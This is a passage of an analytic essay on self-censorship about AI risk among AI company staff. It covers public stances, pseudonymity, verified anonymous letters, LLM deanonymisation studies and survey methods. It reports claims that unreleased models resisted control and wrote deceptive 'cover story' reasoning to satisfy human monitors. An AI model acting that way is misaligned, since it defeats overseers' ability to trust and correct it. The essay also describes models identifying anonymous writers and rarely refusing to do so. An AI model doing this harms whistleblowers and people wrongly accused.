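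Moderate messages have done better in tests of what persuades the general public, while the evidence for plain speaking comes mainly from officials in private meetings and people who came to hear about the subject. Soares's evidence is therefore more relevant to a lobbyist with an hour of a lawmaker's time, and the message tests are more relevant to someone writing a 20-word advertisement.

### The debate over public stances

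In 2025 two writers on the forum LessWrong addressed safety researchers at AI companies who already thought that the race to build superintelligence was unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They asked these researchers to say so publicly, even while continuing to work at the companies, and to press their employers to let staff speak without retaliation. They also wanted the AI safety community to praise those who spoke out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a company and kept quiet.

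Several employees replied, and they disagreed. One at OpenAI opposed a ban or a pause but supported a colleague's right to call for coordination. Another at OpenAI took the danger of superintelligence seriously but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny. This employee felt good about speeding up progress and would support an advance ban only on dangerous kinds of superintelligence. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable called the world's approach "incredibly reckless" and thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. They regularly said such things inside the company with little social penalty.

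A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the fullest defence of saying less. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and did not believe anything less was sure to fail. He expected that if he publicly called for a ban, either nobody would notice or senior figures would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers, making it harder to influence their decisions. He preferred to argue inside the company. He also asked readers to remember that people who stayed silent might simply disagree.

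The replies show that he was right about that. Before the thread, an outsider who knew only that these people worked at AI companies could not have told who wanted a moratorium and who thought the danger was remote. The request to speak out was addressed only to people who wanted a ban, but the proposed suspicion would also fall on colleagues who did not want one.

Soares replied that policymakers look to company researchers for signs of danger, and that cheerful interviews about technical work give them a false impression. He suggested that researchers who think the race is reckless could say so briefly at the beginning or end of an interview. The DeepMind researcher thought that people who did this repeatedly might lose permission to talk to the media, though probably not their jobs. He admitted that his interviews might mislead people about his views, but thought the tradeoff was worth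 it. Part of the harm falls on his listeners, who may not know that he is holding anything back.

A former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while at the company, often without a concrete reason. Someone with that fear could easily mistake it for a strategic reason to say less. Other people hedge because they are sincerely unsure. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one person who put the risk at around 25% would not simply say "stop", because some ways of stopping might make things much worse.

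The proposed norm could also lead researchers to overstate their views. One reader warned that peer pressure would have this effect if the community came to expect public stances. A researcher who thinks the risk is 2% might endorse a ban to prove her motives are good, which would be preference falsification.

Later events gave both sides some evidence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The July 2026 letter asked only for help in building the tools to slow AI down. By the first evening, it had 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4% of their combined staff, according to figures in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The share was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The milder request evidently attracted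 far more people, but the Hugging Face incident had happened in the meantime, and several company leaders had signed. The count also doesn't show what the other 96% thought, since some may never have seen the letter.

Signing a mild letter did not stop people from saying more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the coming explosion in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once you understand the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At least some insiders therefore find it easier to be candid than they used to.

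### Turner on saving political capital

Staying quiet to keep one's influence works only if one eventually uses it. Alex Turner, who criticised Google's Pentagon contract while working at Google DeepMind, discussed this problem after resigning, in his July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. The essay is mainly about military uses of AI, but Turner argues in an appendix that the contract also adds to AI risk directly, because the armed forces may have nobody trained to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The silence he criticises was about weapons and surveillance, not extinction, so the essay is only indirect evidence about why people keep quiet about AI risk.

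Turner first tried to persuade the company from inside. He avoided journalists, wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and sent it to the head of DeepMind, who referred him to policy staff. By Turner's account, they never properly assessed it. He also organised a petition that asked for protection from mass surveillance only for Americans. Many signers wanted it for everyone, but a smaller request seemed more likely to succeed. Google signed a contract without binding limits anyway, and Turner regrets asking for so little.

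He had also sought help from prominent people outside Google. The leaders of an association for safe and ethical AI told a conference that they would poll members about a related dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The poll never took place, and the association made no statement.

Turner considers the defence that such people were saving their political capital for something more important. He answers that this might explain why they avoided a public statement that would have used up some of that capital, but not why they refused private help that would have used none, such as an introduction to a decision-maker at Google. He also expects that if influential people had been fighting behind the scenes, the contract would contain at least some binding limits.

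His first answer is good but slightly overstated, because introducing a campaigner to a powerful acquaintance uses up some goodwill. The second is weaker, because people can fight hard and lose, as Turner did, and he cannot know whether they prevented something worse. He admits that readers can't check his accounts of private conversations. Still, anyone who claims to be saving their influence should be able to say roughly what they would use it for.

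People who wait to speak may also lose their influence first, a risk that is easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher has a 15% chance each year of losing hers for some unrelated reason, such as a reorganisation. Her chance of still having it after five years is about 44% (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Waiting that long makes sense only if speaking then, with her influence intact, would do more than twice as much good as speaking now.

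### What to tell a legislator

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She meets a legislator and talks only about fraud and cyberattacks, and everything she says is true. She may have merely selected a topic, been tactful or deceived him, depending mostly on what he asked and what he will conclude from her silence about catastrophe.

Suppose an AI researcher who is seriously worried about catastrophe meets a man who believes that half of AI researchers share her worry and that the other half would never bring it up. If the meeting is about online fraud, he might expect a worried researcher to mention catastrophe only 10% of the time. When she doesn't, his estimate of the chance that she is worried falls from 50% to about 47%. She has hardly misled him, since she has only chosen what to talk about, as people ordinarily do. If he instead asks what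 worries her most about AI, he might expect a worried researcher to mention catastrophe 90% of the time. If she talks only about fraud, his estimate falls to about 9%. If she foresaw and intended that, she has deceived him without saying anything false about fraud.

She can be tactful, but he should still leave with a roughly accurate idea of what she thinks. She might begin with cyberattacks because he already understands them, then say that she also fears something much worse and would be glad to explain why. That takes one sentence, and she can spend the rest of the hour on fraud. She would keep most of the benefit of moderation unless that sentence makes him stop listening. If she expects it to, she has a dilemma, but the dinner that Soares describes suggests that such expectations are sometimes wrong.

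She also misleads him if she wants a licensing law to prevent a catastrophe but presents it as a measure against fraud, even in a meeting about fraud. He will judge the law by how much fraud it prevents, and may bargain away the clauses she cares about most without knowing what they were for.

Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, but tells a legislator only that some forecasts strike her as "a little overconfident". She may be afraid of seeming complacent, or want to stay on good terms with worried colleagues. If the meeting is about copyright, she needn't raise the subject. But if he is deciding whether to spend public money on preventing extinction, her remark may lead him to think she puts the risk at several per cent. That is worse than leaving the subject out, because it misleads him about her estimate. A worried researcher who puts the risk at 20% also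 misleads him if she calls it a "tail risk".

Mild words are honest if the sceptic is unsure, for instance because she has been wrong about AI before. The legislator can't see her reasons, but he can ask each adviser how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. An adviser may decline to give a number, but she is lying if she gives one she doesn't believe.

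## What anonymous and pseudonymous speech protects, and what it costs

Someone who fears how people will react to her views on AI risk can still state them in full if she leaves off her name. This protects her only as long as nobody works out who she is, and it means readers can't use her identity to help decide whether to believe her.

Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, separates three features of a speaker's identity that people often confuse. Traceability is whether anyone could link her words to her real identity. Durability is whether she keeps the same name over time. Connectedness is whether what she says in one place can reach people elsewhere in her life, such as her boss or her mother. A person who posts on Facebook under her real name has all three. Someone who posts for years under an invented name has durability without connectedness, but may still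 be traceable.

### Four ways to withhold a name

| Form | Who knows the speaker's identity | Does a reputation build up? | Can readers check her expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned post | Usually nobody, though the website may be able to trace her | No | Only from the text itself |
| Lasting pseudonym | Perhaps a few friends or colleagues | Yes, under the invented name | Partly, from her earlier posts |
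| Journalist's confidential source | The reporter, and often an editor | Only the reporter's | No, but the reporter can |
| Verified anonymity | The organiser, at least for a while | No | One fact, such as her employer |

*Doing EA Better* was published unsigned, and its writers feared for their careers and grants. Even an unsigned post may be traceable. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study of Economics Job Market Rumors, a forum where economists post without their names. A flaw in the site's username system let researchers recover the IP addresses behind 66% of posts. An IP address usually leads to a household or an institution rather than a person, but that is enough to worry someone who has criticized her own department.

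An OpenAI employee has built a following under a lasting pseudonym, "Roon". *The Rise of the Anonymous Tech Twitter Account, with Spor*, from the podcast Members of Technical Staff, credits Roon with a popular joke that divides people into "wordcels" and "shape rotators", and claims that some of the most influential figures in technology are or once were anonymous Twitter accounts. Roon also used the pseudonym to sign "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company staff. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list on the day, and it lists Roon 29th, near several founders and chief scientists. Many people further down appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer. Those signatures add to the total, but readers can't compare them with the signers' earlier writing about AI, as Roon's followers could with Roon's.

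They could also complain if the two didn't match. *Online Masquerade*, a philosophical defence of pseudonyms, argues that a stable invented name is a persona people can hold accountable. Roon would lose a large audience by lying, a risk the writer of an unsigned post doesn't face.

A journalist's confidential source is anonymous only to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The sources also said these models had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote deceptive "cover story" reasoning to satisfy human monitors.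 Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

A reporter can ask a source how she knows something, compare her account with other people's and ask the company to reply. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply disputed the sources' main claim. Some of the background was already public, since Evan Hubinger had written under his own name that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

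Readers can't tell how typical the sources were. Some worked outside the two companies. The share of each company's staff that signed the July letter suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI together employ roughly 15,000 people, so even if every source had worked at one of them, they would have been about one in 600 employees. Employees who are satisfied with the precautions also have less reason to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that some well-placed people are alarmed, but readers can't reliably infer from it how many are.

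### Checking who signed, then deleting the names

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" in early 2026. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the signers wanted their own companies to resist the same pressure. They thought officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

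The letter could hardly work if Google's staff doubted that the OpenAI signatures were real, but some signers did not want their employers to know they had signed. The organisers therefore checked that people worked where they said they did, and afterwards deleted the identities of those who wished to stay anonymous. The procedure has four steps, and their order matters:

1. The signer tells the organisers who she is and gives them some evidence of where she works.
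2. The organisers check the evidence. They have to reject impostors and people who sign twice at this stage, because they won't be able to later.
3. They add a line to the public list that gives her employer but not her name.
4. They delete her name and the evidence.

Deleting the list protects the signer against subpoenas as well as leaks. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics demanded names and documents, and an organiser can't hand over a list that no longer exists, although deleting it after a subpoena arrives could be a crime. The signer still has to trust the organisers to keep the list safe and then to delete it. Copies may also survive in backups or in her own sent messages. If she proved her employment from a work email account, her employer might have a copy too.

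Signers are safest once the organisers have deleted the evidence, but their signatures are then hardest to verify because nobody can audit the organisers' checks. An independent auditor could inspect a random sample of signers before the deletion, though this would let one more person see the names. Cryptography might do better. In a discussion of people who appear to work at OpenAI or Anthropic, a forum user called xpe argued that readers should demand stronger proof than an account that merely seems consistent with such a job. The user also thought the technology for this already existed and that the obstacles were mostly social and economic.

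Readers also learn little about a signatory's expertise from an employer's name. The named signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included the chief scientist of OpenAI, but also a recruiter, a content producer and someone who sells to governments. An entry reading "Anonymous, Anthropic" could come from someone in any of these roles. That matters a great deal if readers take the letter as technical advice, though hardly at all if it is meant to show how staff feel.

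### The argument for anonymity

The usual argument has four premises:

- Some people know or believe things about AI risk that the public ought to hear.
- They would suffer for saying them under their own names.
- Withholding their names prevents this.
- Readers can judge what they say without knowing who they are.

The first premise can hold even if the speakers are wrong. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements, admits in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that anonymity shelters many people with badly wrong ideas for every one who is right. She would rather read their comments than miss something important that someone would lose their job for saying. Her reasoning applies equally to a safety researcher who has privately concluded that the danger is tiny and to an engineer who expects a catastrophe.

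There is plenty of evidence that some people would suffer for speaking under their own names, including De Kraker's account of his departure from xAI and the threats that critics of the industry have received. The fear is sometimes exaggerated, but it still keeps people from speaking. A promise that nobody will retaliate may not persuade someone who is frightened, while a pseudonym lets her speak without having to trust that promise.

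The idea that readers should judge words on their content is old. The essays that defended the proposed American constitution appeared under the name "Publius". Moore quotes an eighteenth-century German publisher, Christoph Martin Wieland, who held that "the most nameless son of this earth" had as much right to speak as the president of the academy, provided he had something clever to say. A name can also prejudice readers. People worried about extinction may give an essay that doubts the risk a fairer reading if they don't know that its author works for Meta.

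Readers can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but they mostly can't judge testimony that way. If an unsigned essay claims that forecasts of extinction rest on a mathematical error, anyone competent can look for the error. But if an unsigned post claims that a model deceived its testers last week, readers need to know whether the writer was there. The Axios article contains both kinds of claim. One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them. Anybody could make that argument, and it loses almost nothing by being anonymous. The claim that some models already write cover stories is testimony about systems that outsiders can't examine, so readers have to take Mills's word for it.

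### The argument against it

Critics of anonymity point out that it lets people attack others without consequences to themselves, because their names aren't attached to what they say. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who made this point about a forum where anonymous users abused named women. The abuse could affect the women's lives, while the users were safe from any consequences in their own. Anonymity can therefore silence people as well as free them to speak. For example, a researcher who posts under her own name may stop because of threats from anonymous users.

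Readers also can't see an anonymous writer's interests. A post demanding strict licences for AI companies might come from an employee of the one company that could easily afford them, and a thread mocking talk of extinction might come from someone with a fortune in AI shares. Ten indignant accounts may belong to one person. An anonymous writer can and should disclose her interests, but nobody can check that she has listed them all. Named people hide interests too. Some of OpenAI's former staff had signed secret promises not to criticise it, and readers who knew their names still wouldn't have known about the promises.

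The most serious complaint about anonymous insiders is that nobody can test what they say. Platformer objected to the lack of detail in the "Right to Warn" letter, and anonymity makes this problem worse, because the details that would let outsiders check a story are often the ones that would identify its source. But signing a claim does not make it testable. Jacob Coxon's statement that his colleagues were frightened was just as hard to confirm with his name on it. His name did let readers find out that he had worked with these colleagues, and it gave him a reputation to lose if they contradicted him.

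Requiring real names also harms speakers more than it used to. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay on the hope that identification will reduce misinformation, points out that a name now works as an index to a huge and permanent record of a person's life. If someone had said at a public meeting in 1975 that computers might wipe out humanity, a few dozen people would have heard her name and most would soon have forgotten it. Today a hiring manager can find such a remark in seconds, even if the speaker changed her mind ten years ago.

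Moore thinks a lasting pseudonym answers part of the case against anonymity. Within a forum, other people can demand reasons from a pseudonymous writer, remember her answers and hold her to them. Moore reserves a stronger kind of accountability for people who use power, such as voters or officials, who may have to justify their actions as identifiable individuals. This seems right, and it suggests that the objections to anonymity are strongest for unsigned accusations of fact against a named person and barely apply to unsigned arguments.

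### Experiments on identity rules

In the largest study of these rules, Moore and colleagues collected over 45 million comments from the Huffington Post, an American news website that changed its policy on names twice during the study period. Until December 2013, commenters could invent a new name whenever they liked. The site then made new users verify their accounts through Facebook, though they could still display an invented name. In June 2014 it switched to Facebook's comment system, which showed the name on each person's Facebook profile.

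The researchers scored each comment for "cognitive complexity" by counting words people use to give reasons and weigh alternatives, such as "because" and "perhaps". The average score rose when lasting pseudonyms replaced throwaway names, and fell again under real names. Trolls leaving does not fully explain the rise, because the score also rose by 0.24 points among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change.

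An effect of 0.24 is small. The score adds up ten standardised word counts, so if the counts were unrelated, its standard deviation across comments would be about 3.2 (√10), more than ten times the effect. Moore and colleagues compare the effect with a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. The fall under real names is less certain. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people across the second change, and all of them had already chosen to show their Facebook identity on the site, so the new rule changed little for them. The study also had no comparison group, and the news changed over those two years. The score measures only how complex a comment is, so a high-scoring comment can still be rude or false.

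In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) report a better-designed experiment on AI researchers. They randomly divided papers and reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence into two groups. The reviewers of each paper discussed it in writing before the conference decided whether to accept it. Only one group's reviewers could see each other's names. Each group ended up with 289 reviewers.

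Reviewers who were anonymous to each other wrote an average of 0.53 posts per paper, against 0.46 for those who could see each other's names. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Nearly all of the increase came from senior researchers. Junior researchers posted about equally often in both groups, though one might expect them to be more timid. When names were visible, final decisions were closer to the scores that senior reviewers had given. Anonymity did not make reviewers noticeably less polite. In a survey, reviewers rated feeling safe to express their opinions as the most important consideration in choosing between the two systems. About 7% said they had seen dishonest behaviour, at this conference or elsewhere, that resulted from reviewers knowing each other's names.

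Rastogi and colleagues tested something close to verified anonymity, because the senior academic in charge of each discussion knew everyone's identity in both groups. Their result suggests that a respected person's name can sway a technical discussion more than it should, or that senior reviewers have better judgement and the anonymous discussions lost some of its benefit. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

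Evidence on whether anonymity increases abuse is mixed. An online forum for American soldiers gradually replaced pseudonyms with real identities, and negative comments fell by 89%, according to a figure cited in *A Quantitative Study on Anonymity and Professionalism*. The total number of comments fell too, according to *Does Anonymity Increase the Chance to Get Feedback?* (2016). *A Quantitative Study* itself examined a discussion site for doctors and found no relationship between anonymity and professional conduct. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, which analysed comments on online petitions, found that anonymous commenters were, if anything, very slightly less aggressive than named ones. People who believe they are defending a moral norm may be proud to sign their insults, and some people who attack researchers over AI risk surely believe that.

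Real-name rules tend to reduce how much people say. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) describes a company that stopped letting employees post anonymously on its internal forum. Employees then wrote fewer and shorter posts, on narrower subjects, and got fewer responses. In an experiment with Korean voters, people took part more when they were anonymous, but outside judges thought the discussion was better when participants had some information about each other. That information need not be a name, since knowing that someone is a 38-year-old mother of two reveals more about her than her surname would.

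None of these forums was about AI risk, and few participants had careers at stake. The corporate forum and the conference are the closest comparisons for an AI company that wants candid criticism from its staff, and the evidence from both supports letting people withhold their names from colleagues.

### Language models that identify writers

All of this assumes that a pseudonym hides the writer's identity. Until recently most did, because identifying someone took a skilled investigator many hours, and hardly anyone was worth that much effort. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have greatly reduced the work required.

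Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents information from the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The agents identified 226 of the users (67%), and about nine in ten of their guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a harder test, they started with people's professional profiles and looked for those people's accounts among some 89,000. When set to guess only if it was 99% reliable, the system found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older technique.

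These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. To be able to check the system's answers, the researchers chose people who had linked their forum account to their professional profile. These people weren't hiding, and may have left clues that a whistleblower would avoid. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films, they matched just 2.8% at the same 99% reliability. But Lermen and colleagues argue that a cautious system should make no more false accusations in the real world than in their tests. They also tried to identify the scientists in 33 partly redacted interviews, who had not chosen to be identifiable, and believe they correctly named nine.

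Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents sometimes worked out who people were during harmless tasks, without being asked. A manager who asks an agent to summarise anonymous staff feedback might therefore learn who wrote it, even if she didn't want to know.

By November 2026 models could often recognise a writer from a single text without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 15,136 anonymous reviews from a leading machine-learning conference held in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. These reviewers are largely the people whose opinions on AI risk the public might want to hear.

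The model also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. A username alone may not identify a person, but it can link a throwaway account to one full of personal details. Accuracy depended heavily on how much someone had written, ranging from 2% for people with no posts in the same forum over the previous year to 69% for those with more than 500. Among the conference reviewers, the model correctly named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none by those it rated as unknown.

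Piper noticed the same pattern informally in April. An earlier Claude model identified her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, and even from her college application essay. It couldn't identify friends who had published little, but sometimes named others in their social circle instead, apparently because friends pick up each other's writing habits. In *Claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong discussion, someone found that the model could also identify who wrote an essay about a protest against AI development, though not from much shorter extracts. That essay was already online, so it may have been in the model's training data.

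Wrong attributions could hurt people who had written nothing. When Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident about who wrote a public text, it was right 87% of the time. An employer who treated those answers as proof would accuse the wrong person in about one case in eight. Someone could also frame a colleague by imitating their writing. Desai and colleagues asked a model to imitate Reddit users it could already recognise, and for 45% of them the model then attributed at least one of two fakes to the real user. An accused employee can fairly argue that the attribution may be wrong, but her employer may not accept that.

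Defences against identification are weak. Models refused fewer than 2% of requests to identify a writer. Having an AI rewrite the text reduced two models' success rate on one set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but well-known authors remained easy to recognise. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

### Relying on a pseudonym now

A pseudonym still lowers the risk of retaliation. The engineer with $2 million of shares had an expected loss of $40,000 from publishing a critical essay under her own name. If she uses a pseudonym that has a 5% chance of being linked to her each year, the chance of exposure over five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), and her expected loss falls to about $9,000. If speaking is worth $30,000 to her, she will now publish.

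She can't know whether the right figure is 5% or 30%, and it will probably rise, because a model released in 2030 will be able to read what she posts today. If she is exposed after five years, her employer will see everything she has written in that time rather than one essay. The posts that build a pseudonym's reputation also make its owner easier to identify. In the film test, at 90% reliability, Lermen and colleagues identified about 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

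An anonymous writer who reveals where she works is easier to identify, because it narrows the set of people she could be. In the search for forum accounts, the success rate was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. An anonymous signature on a letter is much safer than an essay because it contains no writing to analyse, though adding a brief comment makes it less safe. A junior engineer who has published nothing usually has more to fear than a famous researcher, but she is harder for a public model to recognise. Her employer, however, has years of her emails and documents, and none of these tests measured how well someone with that material could identify her.

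It is best to assume that a pseudonymous account about AI will delay discovery of the writer's identity but may not prevent it. A delay is enough for a person who expects to leave her job next year, but not for someone whose safety or right to stay in the country depends on never being found.

As pseudonymous writers become easier to identify, many more people will also have to decide whether to expose one. In 2023 Forbes named the person behind "Beff Jezos", an account that campaigned for faster AI development, and argued that the account's growing influence made this a matter of public interest. People who defend such exposure say that an account with a large following can sway investors and officials, and that the public should know if its owner profits from the policies it promotes. Opponents reply that exposure is irreversible, invites harassment and frightens other pseudonymous writers,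 including those who are hiding only an unpopular opinion. A large audience alone seems a poor reason to expose someone, because readers can reject an influential argument without knowing who made it. A hidden financial interest is a better reason, but a reporter can often reveal that the writer runs an AI company without giving the name. Roon's readers, for example, already know that Roon works for OpenAI, so a legal name would tell them little else they need to know. Exposure is easiest to justify when someone uses a pseudonym to threaten people or deceive them about facts, and no smaller disclosure would stop it.

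## How much silence has been measured

Individual cases show that some people keep quiet about AI risk, but not how many. Surveys could help estimate the number, but people who hide their opinions from their employer may also hide them from a survey, because they can't be sure who will see their answers. Such caution can be reasonable. AIWI lists a February 2026 disclosure that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and had used it to find out which employees could have seen information that later leaked.

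Failure to respond may distort a survey more than dishonest answers do. Suppose 10% of a company's staff reply, and 80% of them say they have censored themselves. If none of the other staff have censored themselves, the true share is 8%. If all of them have, it is 98%. More careful questions can't narrow that range, because the people who ignored the survey never read them.

### List experiments

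Survey researchers can use a list experiment when people reply but might not be honest. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The control group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true of them without saying which. The other group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have left my real view of AI risk out of something I published because I feared the reaction". Since the groups were formed at random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both. If the control group's average answer is 1.9 and the other group's is 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 40% of people (2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4). An answer of "two" could refer to any two statements, so it doesn't show whether the sensitive one is true of that person.

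The researchers can then ask the control group the sensitive question directly, since they haven't seen it yet. If only 25% say yes, about 15% of people would hide the truth when asked outright.

The method doesn't protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Researchers can prevent this by including two harmless statements that can't both be true, such as "I joined the company within the past year" and "I have worked here for more than five years." They also have to assume that the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that people count honestly.

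The main drawback of list experiments is that they need very large samples. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and their answers typically differ from the average by about one statement. The margin of error is then about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Matching that precision would take nearly 17,000 people, which is probably more than OpenAI and Anthropic employ combined.

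List experiments on other subjects have often found less concealment than one might expect. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used several in Russia in early 2015 to estimate support for Vladimir Putin, and the results were within about ten points of what people said when asked directly. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) pooled three decades of list experiments and found that answers to direct questions were typically biased by less than ten points. If that holds for AI researchers, an ordinary anonymous survey would be good enough to tell whether self-censorship is rare or common. But few participants in those experiments had an employer who might search their messages, and nobody seems to have run a list experiment on AI company staff.

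### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI has designed a survey that comes close to what is needed. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what stops people from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they could use. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and its ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published results yet.

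Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, so AIWI has to keep out impostors without identifying respondents. It recruits through routes that give some indication of who is replying, asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and removes responses that contradict themselves. These checks would probably stop a casual outsider, but not a former employee or someone who could get the answers from a friend at the company. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may only mean things like how long someone spends on a page, but frightened employees are the most likely to notice the discrepancy.

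The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* gives some findings from an earlier AIWI survey of insiders. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and roughly half were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions probably know more about such policies than their colleagues do, so ignorance may be even more common among staff in general. An engineer who says nothing because she can't tell whether a test result matters isn't censoring herself. She needs someone to ask, and a promise that nobody will retaliate would not get her to speak.

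Reaching staff can be difficult. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The letter concerned the campaign, not a survey, but a less determined group might have decided against contacting that company's employees.

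The most dramatic figure comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

The headline described them as silent "on safety", but the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who kept quiet while her boss exaggerated how well a chatbot summarises invoices would count, as would someone who kept quiet once in ten years and spoke up the rest of the time. Of the people surveyed, 54% said they had kept quiet more than once, so at least 28% had done so only once.

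It is also unclear whether 82% is high. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people working in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. About 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The questions differed and 40 is a small sample, but Movchan's result is roughly what one might expect from any group of office workers.

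A marketing agency benefits from a striking number, so its survey needs careful checking, though the number may still be right. Who took part matters most. "AI workers" could mean people who train the most capable models or people who add chatbots to shopping websites, and the figure is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic unless many of their staff were in the sample. How Movchan recruited people also matters, because people who have held back their views at work are more likely to click on a survey about keeping quiet.

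The sample may have been unusually worried, since 72% would support a pause in advancing AI's capabilities, according to Mousicos. In another recent survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), only somewhat more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, even though slowing is a milder demand than a pause. The two surveys may have used quite different wording and reached different kinds of people, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

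Movchan's figure, even if accurate, covers only what people say to colleagues in meetings. Some people who stay quiet in a meeting write to their manager afterwards. Others argue freely inside the company but say nothing in public, like some of the employees who replied to the LessWrong request for public stances. The survey doesn't measure how often either happens.

### Counting whistleblowers

AIWI has also collected cases of insiders who did speak. It reviewed more than 70 and published 22. Six involve named people and span nearly a decade, while the sixteen anonymous cases all date from between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure.

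That may be true, but the collection is weak evidence for it. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* mentions 30 selected anonymous cases in that year, and the sixteen are those that concerned AI safety. AIWI did not search the whole decade in the same way. The cases also differ greatly in size. One anonymous case is based on more than 30 current and former xAI workers, while one named case includes Daniel Kokotajlo and the public signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter. Counting people or news stories instead of cases would give different totals.

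OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. That could mean their staff have more to report, that they are less afraid, or that more journalists are calling them. If every employee of a company were too frightened to talk to a reporter, that company would not appear in the collection.

### Anonymous signatures on open letters

Open letters provide larger numbers. The copy of "Pacing the Frontier" that akrolsmir saved on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) are anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day and later passed 1,300, so the 24% describes only the early signatories.

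The table compares it with the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 and with the April 2026 letter from Google staff against classified military work. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* gives only approximate figures for the Google letter.

| Letter | Signatories | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Google letter on military AI | Over 560 | Not given exactly | About a third |
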